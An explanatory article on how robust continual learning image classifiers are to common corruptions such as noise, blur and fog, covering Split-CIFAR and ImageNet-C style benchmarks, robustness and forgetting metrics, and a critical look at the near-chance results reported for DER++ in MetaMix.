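# Robustness of Continual Learning Systems to Image Corruptions

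## Learning tasks in sequence and testing on corrupted images

Continual learning trains one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data of earlier tasks. A corruption is a change to an image, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, that does not alter its correct label and was not chosen by an attacker. A continual learning system is robust to corruptions if it still recognises corrupted images of the classes it has learned, including classes whose training images are no longer available. Researchers have mostly studied continual learning and corruption robustness separately. Most continual learning benchmarks use clean test images, and most corruption benchmarks test networks that learned all their classes at once.

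The main practical reason for continual learning is to reduce the cost of keeping a network up to date. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) explain in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that rapidly updating a network on new data alone does not work, so companies tend to retrain it from scratch on both old and new data, which is very expensive.

### Split-CIFAR-10 and forgetting

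Split-CIFAR-10 is a common small example of a task sequence. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten classes. Split-CIFAR-10 divides the classes, in the dataset's order, into five tasks of two: aeroplanes and cars, birds and cats, deer and dogs, frogs and horses, and ships and trucks. The network trains on the aeroplanes and cars, loses access to those photographs, trains on the birds and cats, and so on. After the fifth task, it is tested on images from all ten classes.

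Ordinary training does nothing to protect earlier tasks. Each step adjusts the network's weights to reduce errors on the current images, which usually moves them away from the values that suited earlier ones. The resulting loss of accuracy on earlier tasks is called catastrophic forgetting. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues suggested that the many small changes might mostly cancel out. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed that they do not, and McCloskey and Cohen called the forgetting "catastrophic" because it was much worse than in people. The same network can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed together, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

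Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, measured the effect by training a ResNet-18, a widely used image network, from random weights with 50 passes over each task. Without any protection, it ended at 19.62% accuracy across the ten classes, compared with 92.20% when trained on all ten at once. A network would score about 19.62% if it recognised nearly every ship and truck and labelled every other image as one of those two.

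Buzzega and colleagues also ran an easier version of the test, in which the network is given each image's task and has to distinguish only two classes. Plain training reached 61.02% accuracy, compared with 98.31% for training on all the tasks together. If accuracy on the last task was near 98%, the other four averaged about 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Three scenarios

These two versions of the test correspond to two of the three scenarios that van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) define in *Three types of incremental learning*. They write $\mathcal{X}$ for the set of possible images, $\mathcal{C}$ for the tasks and $\mathcal{Y}$ for the labels within a task, and ask what function the network has to learn.

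In task-incremental learning, the function is $f: \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{C} \to \mathcal{Y}$. The network receives the image and the identity of its task, so for a photograph from the second task it only has to decide between a bird and a cat. In class-incremental learning, the function is $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{C} \times \mathcal{Y}$. The network receives only the image and must choose among all classes seen so far, so it has to distinguish a cat from a dog even though the two never appeared in the same task.

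In domain-incremental learning, $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$, the labels stay the same but the images look different from one task to the next, as when a driving system learns first in sunshine and later in snow. Split-CIFAR-10 fits this scenario badly, and Buzzega and colleagues used Rotated MNIST for it. MNIST is a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each of the 20 tasks in Rotated MNIST contains all ten digits, rotated by an angle specific to that task.

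### Families of methods

Replay methods keep a replay buffer, a small store of examples from earlier tasks, and mix them into later training. The plain form is experience replay (ER), which trains on the stored images and their labels in the usual way. DER++, the stronger of the two methods that Buzzega and colleagues proposed, also stores the raw output scores $z$ that the network gave for each image when the image entered the buffer. Later training then minimises

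$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,\lVert z - h_\theta(x)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\ell(y, f_\theta(x)),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the current task. The middle term holds the network's present scores $h_\theta(x)$ close to the stored ones, and the last is ER's ordinary loss on stored labels. With room for 500 images, ER reached 57.74% on class-incremental Split-CIFAR-10 and DER++ 72.70%. In the task-incremental version the two were almost level, at 93.61% and 93.88%.

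CLS-ER, which Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz published in 2022, combines a replay buffer with two copies of the network. Each copy's weights are a running average of the training network's weights, with one copy updating faster than the other, and the copies' outputs on stored images serve as targets. The design borrows from a theory of human memory. As *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2022) summarises it, the hippocampus picks up recent experience quickly, while the neocortex changes slowly and accumulates general knowledge.

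Regularisation methods add a penalty to the training loss instead of storing examples from earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much each weight mattered for those tasks and penalises changes to it in proportion. Learning without forgetting (LwF) runs the old network on the new task's images and penalises the network being trained when its outputs drift from the old network's outputs. LwF depends on the new images resembling the old ones closely enough to stand in for them.

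Another family of methods starts from a pretrained model, a network already trained on a large general dataset. The simplest version freezes the backbone, the main body of the network that turns an image into a list of features, and trains only a small classifier on top. Other versions keep the backbone frozen and train a few extra parts, such as prompts (learned vectors that enter the network alongside the image) or adapters (small layers inserted between the frozen ones). Training on later tasks cannot overwrite the frozen backbone, but it can still disturb the trainable parts.

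Differences between the families depend heavily on the scenario. The table shows final clean accuracy, the percentage of unaltered test images from the same source as the training images that are classified correctly. The results come from experiments by van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias on Split-CIFAR-100, which has ten tasks of ten classes each.

| Training | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
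|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 61.43 | 18.42 | 7.71 |
| EWC | 76.34 | 21.65 | 8.24 |
| LwF | 78.59 | 29.45 | 25.57 |
| ER, 100 stored images per class | 76.43 | 39.00 | 37.57 |
| All tasks at once | 78.78 | 46.85 | 49.78 |

EWC recovers most of the lost accuracy when the network knows the task, but almost none when it does not. Van de Ven and his co-authors suspect that regularisation alone, unlike replay, gives the network no way to compare classes that never appeared together. Two details qualify the results in the table: all the networks had frozen convolutional layers pretrained on CIFAR-10, and ER had a generous buffer of 100 images per class, a fifth of the training set. The task-incremental column also makes the methods look better than they are, since ten small separate networks, one per task, scored 76.83%, more than either EWC or ER.

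### The standard corruptions

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) set the standard for testing on corrupted images. They applied 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and published the result as ImageNet-C.

| Group | Types | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
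| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, textured windows, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting, local stretching, enlargement of small images, compression |

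Each type comes in five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong), for 75 corruptions in all. Some are barely visible and others nearly destroy the image. A program applies them to clean photographs with some random variation, so no two images have the same fog. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise, for example, is also slightly compressed.

Hendrycks and Dietterich built CIFAR-10-C in the same way from the CIFAR-10 test images, and CIFAR-100-C is its counterpart with 100 classes. They also made four extra corruption types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning methods without using the test corruptions. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, count 19 types in the CIFAR versions and 15 in ImageNet-C, so two averages "on CIFAR-10-C" may cover different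 corruptions, depending on whether they include the extra types. The survey also lists brightness as a digital corruption, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich list it under weather.

Average accuracy on MNIST-C is not comparable with average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, because the two benchmarks use different corruptions and severities. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) chose 15 corruptions from 31 candidates, and only seven of the 15 derive from ImageNet-C and its spare types. Most of the other eight, such as shifting, rotating or shearing the digit or drawing a zigzag across it, suit simple line images. Each of the 15 has one fixed strength instead of the five severities in CIFAR-10-C. An ordinary network that scored 99.22% on clean digits averaged 91.21% on MNIST-C, but only 56.33% on shifted digits.

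All these benchmarks have a rule against training on the test corruptions, and Mu and Gilmer's results show why. Training their network on all 31 candidate corruptions raised its average accuracy on them from 90.4% to 98.0%. When they instead trained on 30 and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each corruption, accuracy averaged 91.7%. The network had learned the particular corruptions in its training set and very little about corruption in general.

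### Clean tasks, unseen corruptions, and four look-alikes

*MetaMix* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) combined task sequences with corrupted test images. It used Split-CIFAR-10, Split-CIFAR-100 and Split-miniImageNet (100 ImageNet classes in ten tasks), and applied the 15 standard corruptions at all five severities to the test images of every task. The training images contained none of these corruptions. The corrupted versions are called Split-CIFAR-10-C, Split-CIFAR-100-C and Split-miniImageNet-C. In this setting, a network may have to recognise a bird in fog after learning birds three tasks earlier from clean photographs, with no fog in any training image. Several related problems use the same terms, but their results do not apply to this setting.

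Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case, because an attacker searches for the small change that makes one particular network fail. Corruption robustness concerns average accuracy over changes that don't take the network into account. The "pessimal noise" among Mu and Gilmer's rejected candidates is hard to classify. It is applied blindly to every test image, like any other noise, but it belongs with the attacks because Mu and Gilmer had tuned its pattern beforehand to do the most damage to one specific network.

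Robustness to adversarial attacks is a poor guide to robustness to common corruptions, and vice versa. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes* (2019) cites proof that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to attack. Three networks trained against attacks scored between 78.86% and 81.14% on MNIST-C, well below the ordinary network's 91.21%, and one of them scored only 10.36% on brightened digits. However, Mu and Gilmer note that such training helps on CIFAR-10-C.

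**Corrupted training data.** "Corrupted Split-CIFAR-10", from *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2025), is different from Split-CIFAR-10-C despite the similar name. Deng and colleagues corrupted the images of one task in the sequence to make it less like the rest. With ordinary replay, final accuracy was 82.01%, compared with 86.20% on the original. The difference reflects a harder sequence to learn and does not show how a network trained on clean images would handle fog. In another experiment, they gave wrong labels to between 5% and 20% of the training images in two tasks. They did not alter the images, so that experiment tests tolerance of wrong labels.

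The tasks in Rotated MNIST differ by rotation, which is also one of the 15 corruptions in MNIST-C, so the same tilted 4 can appear in both tests. A network tested on Rotated MNIST has already trained on digits at that angle, so an error may mean that it has forgotten them. An error on a rotated digit in MNIST-C means that the network failed to generalize from the upright digits it trained on. Training on Rotated MNIST is domain-incremental learning, and so is learning fog, then snow, then noise with the same classes each time.

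In *The CLEAR Benchmark*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2021) sorted internet photographs from 2004 to 2014 into successive periods, with the same 11 classes in each, and tested every model on the period after the one it had just learned. Like corrupted images, these test images are unfamiliar to the model, but the difference comes from changes in how things such as cameras, dresses and laptops looked, and the picture quality need not be worse. They found that testing on images from the same period as the training images inflates the apparent performance of continual learners, which is a reason for caution about accuracy on clean images.

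**New artistic styles.** A pencil sketch of a dog keeps its label and is not an adversarial attack. Test sets such as ImageNet-R collect such images. Unlike corrupted images, they have no clean original. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues point out that every image in a corruption benchmark corresponds to one image in the ordinary test set, so the effect of the change can be measured on the same picture and at a controlled strength. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an early version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's work (2018), already put new styles of known objects in a separate dataset. MNIST-C again has a hard case, a corruption that runs an edge detector over the digit and leaves only its outline. The result looks like a drawing, but it counts as a corruption because a program computed it from a particular test image.

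## How corrupted accuracy and its loss are measured

All the usual measures of a continual learner's robustness are computed from $A(k,i,c,s)$, the network's accuracy after training on task $k$, tested on images from task $i$ with corruption $c$ at severity $s$. $A(k,i,\text{clean})$ is its accuracy on the same images without corruption.

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced a square matrix of accuracies on clean images, with a row for each stage of training and a column for each task. The network is tested on every task after each stage. Repeating the tests under each of the 75 standard corruptions adds 75 more matrices. Split-CIFAR-10 has 15 pairs of a training stage and a task already learned, so a full record for these pairs contains 15 × 76 = 1,140 accuracies. A sequence of ten tasks gives 4,180. Papers usually print a few averages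 of these accuracies, and the ranking of methods can depend on which averages they print.

In class-incremental learning, the number of classes to choose from grows with each task, so accuracy on the first task would probably fall somewhat even if the network forgot nothing. In task-incremental learning, that number stays fixed for each task, which makes a fall in accuracy easier to interpret.

### Corrupted accuracy and the robustness gap

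In *MetaMix*, Wang and colleagues average a task's accuracy over the five severities of each corruption and then over the set $C$ of corruption types:

$$\bar{A}(k,i) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} A(k,i,c,s).$$

Their headline figure is the mean of $\bar{A}(T,i)$ over all $T$ tasks at the end of the sequence. The robustness gap compares the same model on the same classes:

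$$G(k,i) = A(k,i,\text{clean}) - \bar{A}(k,i).$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur roughly as often as they do in the real world, but by convention their benchmark weights all 15 corruption types equally. Noise therefore makes up a fifth of the average, even for a camera whose main problem is fog. Anyone who knows the conditions of use can apply different weights if the paper gives results for each type.

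On ImageNet-C, the usual score is mean corruption error (mCE). It uses error rates $E$, which are 100% minus accuracy, and divides them by the errors of AlexNet, an image network from 2012:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \text{CE}_c.$$

A lower mean corruption error (mCE) is better, and AlexNet scores 100% because each model's error is divided by AlexNet's. The division adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. For example, fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Dividing also means that an extra point of error raises the mCE more on a corruption type that AlexNet handled well.

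Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline can be used, even one that is always wrong. With that baseline, mCE equals 100% minus corrupted accuracy, so the *MetaMix* average is a special case of mCE. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, call mCE only one possible way of averaging and also report ordinary accuracy. The two are easy to confuse. A standard ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, has an mCE of 76.7%, but its accuracy on ImageNet-C is 39.2%, not the 23.3% found by subtracting mCE from 100%.

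Dividing a model's error by AlexNet's is awkward for task sequences because the number of classes grows during training, and a fair comparison would need a separate AlexNet for each stage. Plain corrupted accuracy does not need a baseline model.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also proposed a relative mCE, which takes the increase in a network's error over its clean error for each corruption type and divides it by AlexNet's increase. ResNet-50 has a much lower mCE than AlexNet, but its relative mCE is 105.0%, meaning its error rises slightly more than AlexNet's. Its clean error is 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the apparent progress in corruption robustness between the two networks came from better clean accuracy.

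### Forgetting on clean and corrupted images

Backward transfer (BWT) is the average change in a task's accuracy between the time the network learned it and the end of the sequence. In the clean version by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, it is

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big[A(T,i,\text{clean}) - A(i,i,\text{clean})\big].$$

The sum leaves out the last task because no task follows it. A negative value means forgetting, and a positive value means later tasks helped earlier ones.

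Wang and colleagues put corrupted accuracy into the same formula. For a single task, the forgetting of robustness is

$$F(i) = \bar{A}(i,i) - \bar{A}(T,i),$$

and its average over the first $T-1$ tasks is the corrupted BWT with the sign reversed.

The following numbers are invented. They describe one task of ten classes in task-incremental learning.

| | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Robustness gap |
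|---|---|---|---|
| When learned | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| End of the sequence | 88 | 40 | 48 |
| Change | −2 | −30 | +28 |

On this task, the network's accuracy falls by 2 points on clean images (clean forgetting) and by 30 points on corrupted images (forgetting of robustness). It retains 98% of its original accuracy on clean images and 57% on corrupted images, so a test on clean images alone would miss the larger loss.

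The gap between clean and corrupted accuracy widens by forgetting of robustness minus clean forgetting, which here is 30 − 2 = 28 points. A steady gap does not prove that robustness has survived, because the gap would still be 20 points if both accuracies had fallen by 30.

Forgetting can also rank models in the opposite order from final accuracy. If one model's corrupted accuracy on a task falls from 90% to 60% and another's falls from 60% to 50%, the second model forgets less (10 points against 30), but the first is still more accurate at the end. The robustness gap, which is clean accuracy minus corrupted accuracy, has the same problem. A model with 60% clean and 50% corrupted accuracy has a smaller gap than one with 90% and 60%, but it is less accurate on corrupted images. For someone choosing a model to deploy, final corrupted accuracy matters more than either forgetting or the robustness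 gap.

This also happens with real models. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained several on a 20-task version of rotated MNIST. With two passes over each task, a set of small independent networks, one per task, had zero backward transfer and a final accuracy of 64%. A shared network with a separate input layer for each task lost 11 points on average but finished at 72%.

Measuring the loss as a proportion of the original accuracy gives yet another ranking. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) uses the example of a model that drops from 40% to 30%, losing ten points, or a quarter of its accuracy. A model that drops from 90% to 75% loses more points but only a sixth of its accuracy. The paper therefore adds a forgetting rate, the average relative drop.

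A model can also avoid forgetting by learning very little. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, call the failure to learn new knowledge intransigence and measure it separately from forgetting. Similarly, a network that never recognised birds in fog cannot lose that ability, so a measure of how much robustness was forgotten means little without the starting corrupted accuracy $\bar{A}(i,i)$.

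### Accuracy near chance

Chance is the accuracy that a network would reach by guessing. With equal numbers of test images per class, it is 50% for two classes and 10% for ten, so a corrupted accuracy of 50% is worthless in one test and respectable in the other. One way to allow for this is to calculate the share of above-chance accuracy that survives corruption:

$$S = \frac{\text{corrupted accuracy} - \text{chance}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{chance}}.$$

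$S$ is 1 when corruption does not reduce accuracy, and 0 when the network does no better than guessing on corrupted images. For the invented task, $S$ falls from (70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.75 to (40 − 10) / (88 − 10) = 0.38.

$S$ can show that a method fails about equally badly in two tests even when the gaps are very different. In *MetaMix*'s task-incremental tests, DER++ has a gap of 43.4 points on Split-CIFAR-10 and 65.0 on Split-CIFAR-100, but in both cases corrupted accuracy is within a point of chance and $S$ is about 0.01. The second gap is larger only because chance is lower with ten classes per task than with two.

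*Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* (2018) describes an earlier forgetting ratio that corrects for a lower bound, the accuracy of a randomly initialised network.

$S$ is unreliable when clean accuracy is close to chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs* (2019) had a similar problem with a measure that divides by baseline accuracy. Two small networks seemed to improve on photographs of house numbers because their baseline accuracy was at chance, and small differences in the starting weights were enough to raise accuracy above it.

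In class-incremental learning, a score of about 20%, twice the chance level, can come entirely from the two newest classes, as it does for the unprotected network on Split-CIFAR-10. Calculating $S$ from accuracy averaged over all tasks is safer than using accuracy on one old task, but a value above zero still does not prove that the network remembers the older tasks.

Backward transfer (BWT) carries little information when accuracy is near chance, because accuracy has little room to fall. In task-incremental learning with ten classes per task, a method with 65% corrupted accuracy on a newly learned task can lose 55 points before it reaches chance, while a method that starts at 12% can lose only two. The less accurate method will almost certainly have the better backward transfer. Wang and colleagues saw this floor effect in their own results and wrote that BWT was "no longer a meaningful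 metric" when accuracies differed so much.

Sampling error makes such small changes even harder to interpret. A task in Split-CIFAR-100 has 1,000 test images, so an accuracy of 10% under one corruption at one severity has a standard error of about one percentage point, and a drop from 12% to 10% could easily be noise.

### Four protocols

Researchers have not settled on one set of image corruptions for testing continual learners. The closest to a standard is a set of 15 corruption types, each at five severities. *MetaMix* uses this set, and *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of methods that adjust a network while it is in use, describes the usual benchmarks in the same way.

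In *LCA*, Tran, Vargas and Than (2026) added the four extra corruption types, for a total of 19, and used perturbation sequences, which are series of images where each frame differs slightly from the last, such as by a small rotation. LCA is a training step that realigns a classifier with a pretrained backbone after the backbone has changed.

For their main comparison in *Rethinking Class-incremental Learning in the Era of Large Pre-trained Models*, Marouf, Roy and colleagues (2023) applied three noise types at severity 5 to CIFAR-100, VTAB and OmniBenchmark. The last two have more varied images than CIFAR-100.

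Kundargi, Thopalli and Gokhale (2026), in *Sequentially Acquiring Concept Knowledge to Guide Continual Learning*, tested iCaRL, a replay method, under contrast, frost and JPEG compression corruptions at severities 1, 3 and 5. They ran it with and without their own addition, SACK, which at first favours new classes that resemble what the network has already learned.

| Protocol | Score | Comparisons it allows |
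|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: 15 types, severities 1 to 5 | Final accuracy, for each type and on average | Between methods and between corruption types; with other 15-type results on the same tasks |
| Tran and colleagues: 19 types, severities 1 to 5, plus perturbation sequences | Accuracy on each test set, and the mean of the two | One pretrained system with and without LCA; not with 15-type averages |
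| Marouf and colleagues: three noise types, severity 5 | Accuracy averaged over all stages of training | Between methods under strong noise, on three datasets |
| Kundargi and colleagues: contrast, frost and JPEG, severities 1, 3 and 5 | Accuracy as the sequence proceeds | Between severities and stages, for iCaRL with and without SACK |

The choice of corruptions can matter more than the choice of method. In a supplement, Marouf and colleagues extended their CIFAR-100 test to 11 corruption types, still at severity 5. The same system's average rose from 55.56% to 68.00%, and its lead over the runner-up shrank from 5.13 points to 1.43. Severity also matters. Kundargi and colleagues found that SACK helped iCaRL at severities 1 and 3 but made almost no difference at severity 5.

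Reported accuracy also depends on the stage at which researchers measure it. Marouf and colleagues average over every stage, including the early ones, when the network has few classes to choose from. On clean CIFAR-100, their system scored 91.88% by this measure and 87.60% at the end of the sequence. Neither figure is enough to calculate how much robustness the network forgot, which requires its corrupted accuracy on each task, both when it learned the task and at the end.

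Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced perturbation sequences along with the flip probability, which is how often the predicted class changes from one frame to the next. This measure does not depend on the correct label, so a network that predicts the same class for every image gets a perfect score. Tran and colleagues describe their own measure as one of consistency, but their formula averages accuracy over the frames. They then average the result with corrupted accuracy to get a single robustness score, which can hide changes in opposite directions. For example, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, made one network more robust to corruptions but less stable on perturbation sequences.

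Papers also need to state whether the network is allowed to adapt to the test images. Schneider and colleagues distinguish ad hoc testing, where the network handles each image on its own, from testing after the network has adapted to unlabelled images with the same corruption. Adapting to batches of only eight images reduced their ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 65.0%. Comparing an adapted network with an unadapted one therefore combines the effect of adaptation with the effects of any other differences between them.

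### The jointly trained control

Low corrupted accuracy in a continual learner does not show that continual learning caused it. Networks that learn all their classes at once also do badly on corrupted images. To separate the two causes, a researcher needs a control: a network with the same architecture, starting weights, augmentation and amount of training that learns all the tasks together. The excess gap,

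$$G_{\text{continual}} - G_{\text{joint}},$$

is then the part of the robustness gap that comes with learning in sequence.

In the invented example, the continual learner finished at 88% clean and 40% corrupted accuracy, a gap of 48 points. If a jointly trained network scored 91% and 71% on the same task, its gap would be 20 points and the excess would be 28, so most of the continual learner's gap would come from training in sequence. If the jointly trained network scored 91% and 45%, the excess would be only 2 points. The network would then be almost as fragile without continual learning, and a better method of preventing forgetting would help little.

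Every part of the match between the continual learner and its control matters, because each can change corrupted accuracy by itself. Among networks trained on all of ImageNet at once, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that replacing ResNet-50 with ResNeXt-50, a related design with similar clean accuracy, reduced mCE from 76.7% to 68.2%. Schneider and colleagues reported that AugMix, an augmentation that blends several altered copies of an image, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.3%. If only the continual learner or only the control used AugMix, the comparison would mostly measure the effect of AugMix.

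Joint training is already a common reference point on clean images. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) divides a continual learner's accuracy by that of a network trained offline (on all the data at once). *Continual Learning* (2020) describes a similar ratio, which equals 1 when the two perform identically and exceeds 1 when the offline network does worse. On rotated MNIST with five passes, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured 89% accuracy for a network trained on shuffled data and 43% for the same kind of network trained on the tasks in order, so learning in order lowered accuracy by 46 points.

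The main corruption results in all four protocols lack this control and compare continual learners only with one another. Wang and colleagues write that continual learners are "even more vulnerable" to corruptions than the ordinary classifiers in earlier work. DER++ does fail on corrupted images in their experiments, but without a matched network trained on all the classes together, the results do not show how much of the failure comes from learning in sequence.

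A prototype classifier is a simple continual learner that keeps a pretrained backbone frozen, represents each class by the average features of its training images, and assigns a new image to the class it matches best. The order of the classes does not affect these averages, so joint training would produce exactly the same classifier and no separate control is needed. When Marouf and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-100, its accuracy averaged over all stages was 86.27% on clean images and 40.48% under strong noise, a drop of about 46 points to which forgetting did not contribute.

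The excess gap can also mislead when clean accuracy is low. A class-incremental learner with 20% clean accuracy cannot have a gap of more than 20 points, while a jointly trained network at 92% could easily lose 30. The excess gap would then be negative, even though the continual learner is much worse on both clean and corrupted images. It is safest to report clean and corrupted accuracy for both networks, along with $S$ for each.

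### Seen and unseen corruptions

A corruption is seen if the network trained on images with it, and unseen otherwise. Mu and Gilmer's experiments on digits showed that accuracy on seen corruptions is a poor guide to accuracy on unseen ones, so the test corruptions have to be unseen.

In practice, the boundary is less sharp. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with ordinary cropping and mirroring. Wang and colleagues trained with nine operations, including rotation, shearing and posterising (reducing the number of colour levels). None of the nine is among the 15 test types, but one, autocontrast, stretches an image's range of brightness and so is somewhat related to the contrast corruption.

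Tuning can leak information about the test corruptions even if no corrupted image enters the training set. If a researcher tries 20 augmentation strengths and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on the 15 test corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, that accuracy will probably be too optimistic for other corruptions. The four spare types exist so that researchers can tune without using the test corruptions. Schneider and colleagues used them to choose how much weight their method gives to statistics from the training images. Testing on all 19 types leaves no standard corruptions for tuning.

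In a task sequence, a corruption can appear in the training images of some classes but not others, a case that does not arise in ordinary training. If the training photographs of birds were foggy and those of ships were clear, a test on foggy ships would measure whether robustness to fog carries over from birds to ships. Wang and colleagues contrast their benchmark with Continual Active Adaptation, an earlier method for sequences in which the classes stay the same and each task has its own corruption. That method's tests use corruptions from earlier training, so errors may reflect forgetting, as with Rotated MNIST.

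For a pretrained model, "unseen" corruptions can only mean corruptions absent from the task sequence. Schneider and colleagues tested networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, a collection so large that it almost certainly includes blurred, foggy and heavily compressed photographs. A fair control starts from the same pretrained weights, so that both networks have had the same exposure to corruptions during pretraining.

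## How far accuracy falls on corrupted images

The largest reported fall in accuracy comes from *MetaMix*, the first benchmark built for this problem. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean images using the replay method DER++ with a buffer of 500 images. They measured its average accuracy over all tasks after training on the last one.

When the network was given each image's task, its accuracy on Split-CIFAR-10 fell from 93.9% on clean images to 50.5% on corrupted ones. It fell from 75.6% to 10.6% on Split-CIFAR-100 and from 61.3% to 9.8% on Split-miniImageNet. All three accuracies on corrupted images are close to chance, which is 50% on Split-CIFAR-10 and 10% on the other two datasets.

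The class-incremental results are just as low. Two of the table's clean figures for that scenario come from other papers. Buzzega and colleagues measured the 72.7% on Split-CIFAR-10. *What Must Replay Preserve?* (2026) reports 37.6% for DER++ on ten-task Split-CIFAR-100 with the same buffer size, close to the 38.25% in an earlier paper it cites.

| DER++, 500 stored images | Chance | Clean | Corrupted |
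|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental Split-CIFAR-10 | 50 | 93.9 | 50.5 |
| Task-incremental Split-CIFAR-100 | 10 | 75.6 | 10.6 |
| Task-incremental Split-miniImageNet | 10 | 61.3 | 9.8 |
| Class-incremental Split-CIFAR-10 | 10 | 72.7 | 12.9 |
| Class-incremental Split-CIFAR-100 | 1 | 37.6 | 0.8 |
| Class-incremental Split-miniImageNet | 1 | – | 1.0 |

CLS-ER, the other replay method they tested, did no better, scoring 0.87% on corrupted class-incremental Split-CIFAR-100 and 1.05% on Split-miniImageNet, according to the supplementary material for *MetaMix*. Wang and colleagues conclude that continual learners do not generalise to common corruptions and are highly unreliable where safety matters.

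### Signs of a fault in the test

On task-incremental Split-CIFAR-100, DER++ scored 10.46% under Gaussian noise and 10.79% under changed brightness. Its scores across all 15 corruption types fell between 10.26% and 10.79%, a range not much wider than the differences between repeated runs. Such similar scores are hard to reconcile with how much the corruptions differ in strength.

The averages also put an upper limit on accuracy at severity 1. On Split-CIFAR-10, DER++ averaged 50.29% over the five severities of brightness. Even if it was at chance (50%) on severities 2 to 5, it can't have scored more than 51.45% on severity 1. A network that gets 94% of clean images right would have to fall almost to chance when the images become slightly brighter.

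Some of the class-incremental results are even more uniform. DER++ scored 1.01% under all 15 corruptions on Split-miniImageNet, and 0.99% under all 15 on Split-CIFAR-100 with a buffer of 3,000 images. A network that gives the same answer to every image scores 1% when there are 100 equally common classes, so the output in these tests seems to have depended very little on the image.

The DER++ baseline varies more on class-incremental Split-CIFAR-10. Oddly, it was slightly more accurate under Gaussian noise (15.03%) than under changed brightness (13.66%). The MetaMix method was much less accurate under noise (59.60%) than under changed brightness (70.53%).

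Enlarging the buffer from 500 to 3,000 images did not help DER++ either. Its accuracy on corrupted images in task-incremental Split-CIFAR-100 went from 10.60% to 10.65%, while MetaMix's rose from 66.43% to 75.56%.

Forgetting cannot explain the low scores, because they were already low when each task was new. On task-incremental Split-CIFAR-10, the supplement reports a backward transfer of −1.55 points on corrupted images, so the network must have averaged only about 52% on the first four tasks right after learning each one. After the first task, the network had received only ordinary training on aeroplanes and cars, with no earlier task to forget.

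**Higher accuracy on corrupted images than on clean ones**

The supplement also lists clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for DER++ alone and with each of six training methods. It does not specify the scenario, but the 93.56% for plain DER++ fits only the task-incremental one. The table compares these figures with the supplement's accuracies on corrupted images.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
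| DER++ alone | 93.56 | 50.45 | −43.11 |
| With Maxup | 91.07 | 47.75 | −43.32 |
| With RandAugment | 90.83 | 54.39 | −36.44 |
| With MetaMix | 89.51 | 91.01 | +1.50 |
| With AugMix | 89.39 | 89.83 | +0.44 |
| With adversarial training | 86.73 | 51.36 | −35.37 |
| With DeepAugment | 83.28 | 49.49 | −33.79 |

Five of the seven networks fall to within a few percentage points of chance, and the other two do slightly better on corrupted images than on clean ones. MetaMix, which learns how to mix altered copies of each training image, was more accurate on 12 of the 15 corruption types than on clean images. It scored 94.12% on images with defocus blur and 94.40% on images with changed brightness, compared with 89.51% on the originals. Good augmentation can greatly reduce the accuracy lost to corruption, but blurred images should not be easier to recognise than the originals.

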